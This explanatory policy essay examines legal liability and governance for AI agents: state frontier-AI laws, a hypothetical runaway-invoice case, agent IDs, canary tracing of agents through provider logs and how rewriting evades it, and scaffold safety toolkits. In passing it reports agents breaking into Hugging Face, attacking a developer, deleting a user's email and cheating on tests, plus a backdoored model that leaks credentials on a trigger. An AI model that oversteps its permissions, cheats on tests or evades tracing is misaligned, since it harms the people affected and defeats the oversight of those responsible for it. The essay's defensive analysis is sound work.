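California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

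A builder who calls a model through an API has trained nothing, so SB 53 doesn't apply to them. Fine-tuning rarely changes this. The law counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, so a modified copy of a frontier model may be a frontier model too. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the law's threshold themselves. Anthropic, for example, used roughly one forty-thousandth of that threshold to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

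Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, listing its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require developers to check whether customers respect the restrictions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have gone much further by extending a developer's duty of care to copies of its model that other people had modified.

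SB 53 reaches downstream use indirectly. If a large developer's framework includes a promise to monitor API customers, breaking it can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can drop the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The law targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The attacks by the hacker who used Cairn to break into more than 100 companies would almost certainly not meet the threshold, since the known damage is far below $1 billion.

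New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to the law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's text of the Act also requires large frontier developers to register with a new state office and help pay for it. Only these developers have to register, so other builders are not exposed to the clause that penalises "any person" who operates a large frontier model without the required registration.

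*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that legislators could easily write the wrong rules, so the law makes the companies with the most expertise disclose evidence that can inform later rules. This is a sensible way to learn about models, but it produces little evidence about agents built elsewhere. Members of the public can report critical incidents in both states, though few accidents with a small firm's agent would qualify.

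These laws may also face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal a state law by itself.

### The White House accord

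On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

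| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | None announced |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only | None |
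| Duties concerning what customers build | Publish intended uses and restrictions | The same | None announced |

Both state laws require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The accord mainly addresses incidents like the intrusion at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did something OpenAI hadn't intended. It could also help builders, because their agents inherit the behavior of the models they run on. It is less relevant when an agent hacks a company on its operator's orders, because the agent is then doing what the operator intended. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, also hasn't signed it.

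### California's bar on blaming the AI

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. Lawsuits at least reach everyone who builds or runs an agent, including small developers and operators.

The most common claim would be negligence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the usual test is whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and whether the breach in fact caused the injury and was connected to it closely enough for the law to impose liability.

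An operator might argue that the agent caused the injury by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about C$800.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out this defence in civil cases. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Most of the concern behind the law was about chatbots. Assemblymember Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm. But the law's wording covers agents equally.

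The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more at fault.

An operator can't plead that the agent acted alone, but it could still escape responsibility in many of the same cases by arguing that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to act as it did. That argument should become harder to make as evidence about agents accumulates. Gray Swan found that agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its test runs, so a business that chose that model for unsupervised work would struggle to argue that the cheating was unforeseeable.

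### A bookkeeping firm and a dentist

Suppose a four-person bookkeeping firm in San Diego runs an agent that sends invoices to its clients' computers. The agent uses a closed model through an API, a free framework, and a free skill that the firm downloaded from a public registry.

The skill's faulty instructions tell the agent to keep resending an invoice, with no limit, until the server confirms that it arrived. One client has closed, and its old network address now belongs to a dentist. Over a weekend, the agent sends the same invoice there hundreds of thousands of times. The dentist's booking system crashes and loses a week of appointments. Repairs cost $12,000, and the dentist loses $28,000 of business.

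The firm is the obvious defendant, because it chose the skill, gave the agent network access and left it running all weekend. AB 316 stops the firm from blaming the agent. The firm could argue that it checked the registry's scanners and saw no warning, which a court might accept as reasonable for a small business. But Xiong and Zhang found that even the best scanner on ClawHub missed many of the skills that needed review. A simple limit on repeated messages would also have prevented the crash, whatever the skill contained.

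The skill's author made the original mistake, but suing them may be difficult. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on it. The court reasoned that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, though it suggested that software might be different. A skill is partly written advice and partly software, so either side could cite the case. An author who hid an attack in the skill would face much greater legal risk, including possible criminal charges.

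The framework's maintainers could have limited repeated requests by default. If they knew that agents often got stuck in loops, they would have difficulty calling the accident unforeseeable. Their best reply is that the framework did what its documentation described and the firm could have changed the settings. Free software licences usually disclaim liability, which helps the maintainers against the firm but not against the dentist, who never agreed to the licence.

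The model's developer has the weakest connection to the mistake, because the model followed its instructions. The dentist could argue that a well-made model would have stopped after the first thousand failures, or that the developer should have noticed so many identical requests. The claim would be much stronger if the skill had set a limit and the model had ignored it.

The dentist might prefer to sue under product liability law, which can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, so the argument has some chance. This strict rule generally applies to commercial sellers, so it probably wouldn't cover a hobbyist who gave away a skill. A company that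 supplies a sound component also isn't usually liable for what someone else builds with it, which favours the model developer.

Consumer protection law is even less useful here. If a company had sold the agent with the claim that it never acts without approval, regulators could punish the company for that false claim, but the dentist bought nothing and relied on no one's advertising.

Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers, and they disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. So the dentist could prove that everyone involved was careless and still not recover the lost business.

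### Agency law and hacking law

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. Employers have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule covered software, the dentist would only need to show that a human clerk who sent one invoice hundreds of thousands of times would be negligent, not that the firm had set up the software carelessly. But software isn't a legal person, so courts have no settled basis for applying the rule to it.

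In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue the software company Workday over its screening tools, on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring to the company. Under that theory, the legal agent was Workday itself, not its software, though the ruling is sometimes misread on this point. A third-party builder that sells an AI agent to do a regulated job may therefore share its customer's legal duties.

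The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter or damage a computer without authorisation. The bookkeeping firm thought it was contacting a client, so it probably lacked that intent. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but not over negligently designed software, so the dentist couldn't use it against an honest skill author or maintainer. The dentist could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against them.

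A website may object to an agent even when the user has authorized it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 because its Comet browser could shop through customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that a customer's permission was probably not enough without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's view prevails, builders will need to check that both the user and the website accept the agent. That would help websites keep out dangerous agents, but it would also help large shops keep out competitors.

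### Who should bear the cost

Most legal commentary on these agents finds gaps in the law, but there is much less agreement on who should fill them. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

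There is a good practical argument for putting more of the cost on developers. A developer that fixes a model's tendency to repeat failed actions improves every agent that uses the new version, while the bookkeeping firm can improve only its own agent. Developers also have the money to pay victims and the expertise to test for these problems.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should follow what each party knows and controls. He objects to rules that assume one company makes a product and can control everything people do with it. His main example is a California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages. The law suited Apple and Microsoft but not volunteer projects, some of which have no user accounts. Legislators later excluded software that people may freely copy, change and redistribute, and clarified that the law did not cover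 mere components.

Slater doesn't want a general exemption for open software, and his principle leads to sensible results for most of the bookkeeping case. The firm controlled the agent's access, so it should bear much of the cost. The maintainers controlled the defaults but knew nothing about the dentist.

The principle works less well for developers who could know more but choose not to. If liability depended only on actual knowledge, a developer could reduce its risk by keeping fewer records of API traffic. Releasing the weights would reduce it further, since the developer would then see and control almost nothing about how the model is used. Negligence law partly avoids this problem because liability can also depend on what a careful company should have known. That seems a better test for developers, provided that courts consider what was reasonably foreseeable at the time of release,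 when an open-weight developer could still decide not to release the weights.

### When the person at fault can't pay

Even a perfect division of blame won't help a victim who can't collect. Suppose a California jury divides responsibility for the dentist's $40,000 loss as follows, and finds every party except the dentist legally liable:

| Party | Share of fault | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping firm | 50% | $20,000 |
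| Skill author | 30% | $12,000 |
| Framework maintainers | 5% | $2,000 |
| Model developer | 5% | $2,000 |
| Dentist, for keeping no backup | 10% | $4,000 |

The dentist can recover $36,000. For financial losses like these, California lets a victim collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then seek the excess from the others. If the firm goes bankrupt and nobody can find the skill's author, the model developer might have to pay all $36,000 even though it bears only 5% of the fault. Many other states limit each defendant's payment to its own share. In those states, the dentist would get $2,000 from the developer and perhaps another $2,000 from the maintainers.

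California's rule is better for victims, but it gives them a strong reason to sue any party with money, however minor its role. This would worry volunteer maintainers more than OpenAI, which can easily afford $36,000.

If an unknown operator is the only person at fault, the victim may have nobody else to sue. Scott Shambaugh never publicly learned who ran the agent that attacked him. American courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants, and a judge can order a website to hand over account records, but the process costs money and works only if the records lead to a real person. Even if the victim finds the operator, an operator with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit.

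In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil suggested requiring developers to carry liability coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A similar requirement for operators would work roughly like car insurance, giving victims someone to collect from. Insurers could charge less when an agent runs in a sandbox or needs approval for risky actions, which would give careless builders a financial reason to improve.

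Insurance against ordinary accidents might be cheap. If 100,000 agents each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $40,000 in damage, the expected cost would be 40 cents per agent per year. But if a flaw in a shared model made 1% of them fail together, the damage would be $40 million, about 1,000 times the average year's claims. Insurers would have to charge for that possibility or exclude it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, so a small firm may have less cover than it thinks.

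Insurance also works only if people buy it. A hosted platform could require proof of insurance before it runs an agent. Someone running an agent on an open-weight model at home wouldn't have to show proof to anyone, and a criminal would have no reason to buy a policy.

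## 2024 to 2026: proposals for tracing agents and reaching their builders

Lawsuits and insurance are little use to a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. Scott Shambaugh knew the agent's account name and could read its blog and public activity log, but he couldn't tell from these who ran it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to link an agent to the person running it. Other proposals rely on companies that could limit a harmful agent without knowing whose it is.

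### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote the best-known proposals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed three ways to see what agents are doing: identifiers that show which agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) then worked out the identifiers in detail.

In the proposal, an agent's ID works like the tail number on an aircraft, which leads an investigator to that aircraft's maintenance and accident records. Each ID belongs to one "instance", roughly one session with one user. A model's name wouldn't be enough, because two agents on the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

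Chan and colleagues don't prescribe a format, but an ID for the shop's refunds agent might look like this:

```
identifier:          a unique string for this session
issued by:           the company hosting the agent
model:               name, version, link to safety tests
past incidents:      link to a public record
started by:          a person, not another agent
person responsible:  hidden, except from authorities
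signature:           proof of who issued the ID
```

The "started by" line matters because one agent can start hundreds of others. If each agent's ID includes the ID of the agent that started it, an investigator can follow the chain back to the first agent.

Anyone can copy a string of characters, so the ID also needs protection against fraud. The encryption that websites already use stops people from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and a digital signature makes it hard to forge one in someone else's name. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, unless the issuer ties the ID to what the agent sends. A signature proves only who issued the ID, so the recipient must still trust the issuer to have told the truth.

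A company that hosts agents is the obvious issuer of agent IDs, since it has an account for each customer and runs the agent loop. People who run their own agents would have to issue their own IDs, which others would have little reason to rely on unless someone trustworthy had checked them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers showing which developer is accountable. For an agent built on another company's model, naming the operator would usually be more useful.

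Operators would need a reason to give their agents IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services could limit how fast agents without IDs can make requests, and that websites could let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. They point out that HTTPS, the system that authenticates websites, became normal without central enforcement because browsers and search engines pushed for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same comparison and argues that agents will also need shared systems for making agreements and for detecting and repairing harm.

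These are good incentives for an honest business whose agent books hotels all day, but they have much less effect on a scammer, who can accept slower service or have the agent pretend to be a person. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think agents without them should keep some access.

### Tracing an agent through its model

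*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that had no ID when it caused harm, through the company that runs its model.

Tracing an agent is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim, who can see what the agent did, and the provider, which has the model calls and the account behind them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies investigated separately, and nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI.

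Chocron and colleagues connect the two halves with a "canary", distinctive content that investigators plant where the agent will read it. Because the scaffold passes what it reads to the model, the canary should turn up in the provider's logs. GitHub might have used this on the agent that attacked Shambaugh:

1. GitHub's abuse team replies to the agent's code submission and includes an invented reference number. The agent reads the reply, and its scaffold sends the text to the model.
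2. GitHub notes roughly when this happened, then sends the number and a short time window to every provider taking part.
3. Each provider searches its own logs for that window.
4. A provider that finds the number identifies the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or give the result to GitHub for further investigation.

GitHub would have had to ask several companies, because the operator switched between their models. The companies would also have identified an account rather than a person, so if the operator had used a stolen API key, the account would have been the victim's.

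Investigators can't always talk to the agent. If it is moving through a company's computers, they have to guess which computer it will reach next and plant the canary there. If they guess wrong, they find nothing, which is better than accusing the wrong person.

The protocol works without the operator's help, but it requires three other things. Providers must keep logs that link each input to a time and an account, they must search those logs honestly, and the investigator must be able to put text in front of the agent within a known period. Chocron and colleagues cover open-weight models run by an inference provider, but exclude agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls, because no outside company has logs to search.

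### How well the tracing works

A reference number works very well when the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, the search recovered every number planted in a conversation or a server's response. The main risk is that the number never reaches the model, perhaps because a voice agent mishears it or software summarises the page before the model reads it.

A malicious operator can have incoming text rewritten before the provider receives it, which destroys an exact number used for tracing. For these cases the researchers use ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each feature is common, so investigators choose a random combination and keep it secret. The conversation tests used five features from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations, and the provider reported a match if it detected at least three of the five.

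| Setting | Features needed, out of five | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the features | Unrelated sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list can therefore escape most traces in conversations by rewriting messages, but this makes the agent less effective. In a version of the test with nine planted features, the rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In one set of hacking exercises, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. This would hurt a hacker more than a romance scammer, who may not mind sending long, vague messages.

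False matches seem a bigger problem than evasion. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the time window:

```
false matches at 1.5%                = 10,000 × 0.015 = 150
false matches at a stricter setting  = 10,000 × 0.002 = 20
```

The stricter setting plants nine features and requires six of them for a match, and it finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. Investigators would also have about 20 innocent suspects, or about 2,000 with a million active conversations.

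If false matches were independent, repeating the trace with new features would cut the number of innocent suspects from 20 to an average of 0.04, but the chance of finding the right account both times would fall to 62% (0.79²). The agent would also have to remain active and keep using the same account. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list for people to review. This is sensible because a provider that suspended every match would mostly punish innocent customers.

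Results in real use could also be worse. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking came from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

### What tracing costs in privacy

The provider runs the search internally, so investigators don't see other customers' text, and nobody has to register an agent in advance. Chocron and colleagues also want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, with an auditable record of each request.

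Even so, the protocol needs searchable logs, and many business customers pay for arrangements that leave none. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes systems that send an encrypted prompt to a protected machine, where only publicly checked code can read it. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. A provider might be able to run the tracing search inside the protected machine, but it would have to build in the search beforehand and persuade customers to accept it.

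Stored prompts are also a target for theft. Miller reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them, which exposed a breach or misuse. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers. A law requiring every small inference provider to keep logs would create more places where prompts could be stolen or misused.

### Duties for companies that run models

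Inference providers are the best remaining point of control for open-weight agents that don't run on home computers. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asking governments to require model developers, inference providers, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". OpenAI defines a deployer as an organisation that serves models or AI applications to users, so the term covers many third-party builders.

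Slater also holds that duties should be divided according to what each party controls. This makes sense here because an inference provider can cut off a customer, while the firm that built the agent can restrict its tools.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these new duties, because they would raise costs for inference providers that serve Kimi or GLM, which compete with OpenAI's own models, often on price. The blueprint also cites the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards, although OpenAI's own agents caused it. But OpenAI asks for duties on frontier developers too, so the proposal isn't simply an attempt to burden rivals.

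Another objection is practical. The Institute for Security and Technology found that an earlier OpenAI framework depended on evaluation methods and other groundwork that weren't ready. The term "secure" has a similar problem, because a two-person inference provider would need to know whether it means a locked server room, passport checks for every customer or software that scans every prompt.

Governments could require companies that rent out chips to verify who is paying and to end the rental after a credible complaint, though a determined attacker could rent chips in a country without such a rule.

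### Download sites and skill registries

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Sites that distribute weights are a weak chokepoint for files that are already public. Even if Hugging Face removed every altered copy of GLM-5.3 it found, anyone with a copy could post it elsewhere. Removal would still have some value, mainly by stopping people who weren't looking very hard.

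These sites can do more for careful builders, who want to know that a file is genuine. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. A signature can confirm that nobody has changed the file since its developer published it.

Testing can't replace this check. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. When the model ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and its input contained the trigger, it disclosed a project's credentials. A builder whose tests didn't include the trigger would have noticed nothing wrong.

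Skill registries could require signatures too, and verify the identity of anyone who publishes a skill that runs commands. Verification would make it easier to find the author of a malicious skill, though a signature shows only who wrote a skill, not whether it is well written. Unlike a provider's account rules, registry checks can protect a fully local agent, as long as its operator gets skills from the registry.

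### Websites, payment firms and defenders

To buy something, post online or break into another system, a local agent has to contact a computer that someone else controls. Websites could ask agents for an ID and slow down those without one. An agent making five requests a second can make 1,000 in just over three minutes. At one request a minute, it would need almost 17 hours, which gives the site's staff time to notice. The limit is weaker if the operator can spread the requests over many internet addresses.

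Payment firms are better placed because they usually already have to identify their customers. A card company could let people give an agent its own card number with a $50 limit, and ask the cardholder to approve anything larger. This would help with both careless and hijacked agents, and the card company wouldn't need to know which model the agent used.

Both are weak against an agent that uses its operator's browser and passes for a person. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may stop working as AI improves. A website that can't tell agents from people would have to check everyone to enforce an ID rule.

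Defenders can avoid this problem by making their systems harder for anyone to break into. In its 2026 action plan, OpenAI said that AI with advanced hacking abilities would almost certainly become available worldwide. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter supported by other organisations, therefore asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses now, and asks governments to fund this work for essential services that can't afford it. It also asks AI companies to make agents' identities traceable. The advice is sound, even though OpenAI sells tools for this work.

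If the sites breached through Cairn had been as well defended as the ones that held out, the hacker would have spent $5,000 without getting into any of them. But better security does little for someone in Shambaugh's position, because the agent published an article about him without breaking into anything.

### A safeguard the builder has to install

Software inside an agent's scaffold can also restrict what the agent does. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a free, open-source package that checks each action against the builder's rules before the agent carries it out. Nearly all checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond. The toolkit also includes plugin signing, an emergency stop switch, and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with the agent's behaviour. It works with LangChain, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK and several other frameworks.

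A rule in this kind of software could have stopped Summer Yue's agent from deleting her email. The software runs alongside the agent, so it works equally well with a model on a home computer.

The toolkit also gives each agent a cryptographic identity, which lets other agents recognise an agent they have dealt with before. This identity isn't enough to find the agent's owner unless someone has checked who holds the key.

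Microsoft says it built its toolkit to check every action because "optional security tends to go unadopted." But builders still have to install the toolkit, write sensible rules and leave them switched on, which someone building an agent to steal credit cards won't do.

### Anonymity, surveillance and small builders

People have good reasons to stay anonymous online. Someone might use an agent to look for a divorce lawyer, or for a new job while still employed, and an ID that follows the agent from site to site could reveal either search. Chan and colleagues propose showing different information to different parties, and think a link to the user may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. A website might learn that a reputable company vouches for the agent, while only a court could learn the customer's name. This works well as long as the company keeps the name safe, but Chan and colleagues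 concede that once someone has identifying information, it is hard to stop them from passing it on.

Tracing is more worrying, because a canary works on any page an agent reads. A government could plant one in an opposition newspaper and ask providers which customers' agents had read it. Audits and authorised requests are reasonable protection where courts are independent. Elsewhere, people may need protection from the authorised body itself, and providers would have to be willing to refuse its requests. I think providers should limit tracing to agents that have already caused documented harm and publish how many requests they receive.

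Agent IDs could also put small builders at a disadvantage. If websites trust only IDs from a few large companies, a student's home-made agent could get slower service than an identical one on Amazon's platform. *Visibility into AI Agents* treats this kind of concentrated power as a risk of its own proposals. IDs could become available free, as website certificates have, but a free ID would prove little, just as a free certificate proves only that someone controls a web address. More checking by the issuer would make an ID more useful but harder for a hobbyist to get.

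Some of the burden is avoidable. A small builder can add a spending limit or an approval step at almost no cost, so rules could start with agents that spend other people's money or contact strangers, and exempt those that only sort their owner's inbox.

### Which measures work on which agents

The table assumes that the companies involved cooperate. "Yes" means that a measure can affect the agent, not that it will stop a determined operator.

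| Measure | Developer's finished product | Hosted agent platform | API with own scaffold | Open weights at an inference provider | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Developer can issue them | Platform can issue them | If the operator adds them | If the operator adds them | If the operator adds them |
| Tracing through model logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duties on companies that run models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
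| Removing altered weights from download sites | No | Only if it offers open models | No | A little | Only before the download |
| Checks at skill registries | If it uses their skills | If it uses their skills | If it uses their skills | If it uses their skills | If it uses their skills |
| ID checks by websites and payment firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better-defended targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
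| Safety software in the scaffold | Developer decides | Platform or customer decides | Builder decides | Builder decides | Builder decides |

ID checks and better-defended targets, the two measures that work on a fully local agent without its operator's cooperation, both depend on the agent contacting someone else's computer. An agent that only gives its operator advice may never do so. If the advice is about making a poison, the first outsider with a chance to intervene might be the company selling the chemicals.
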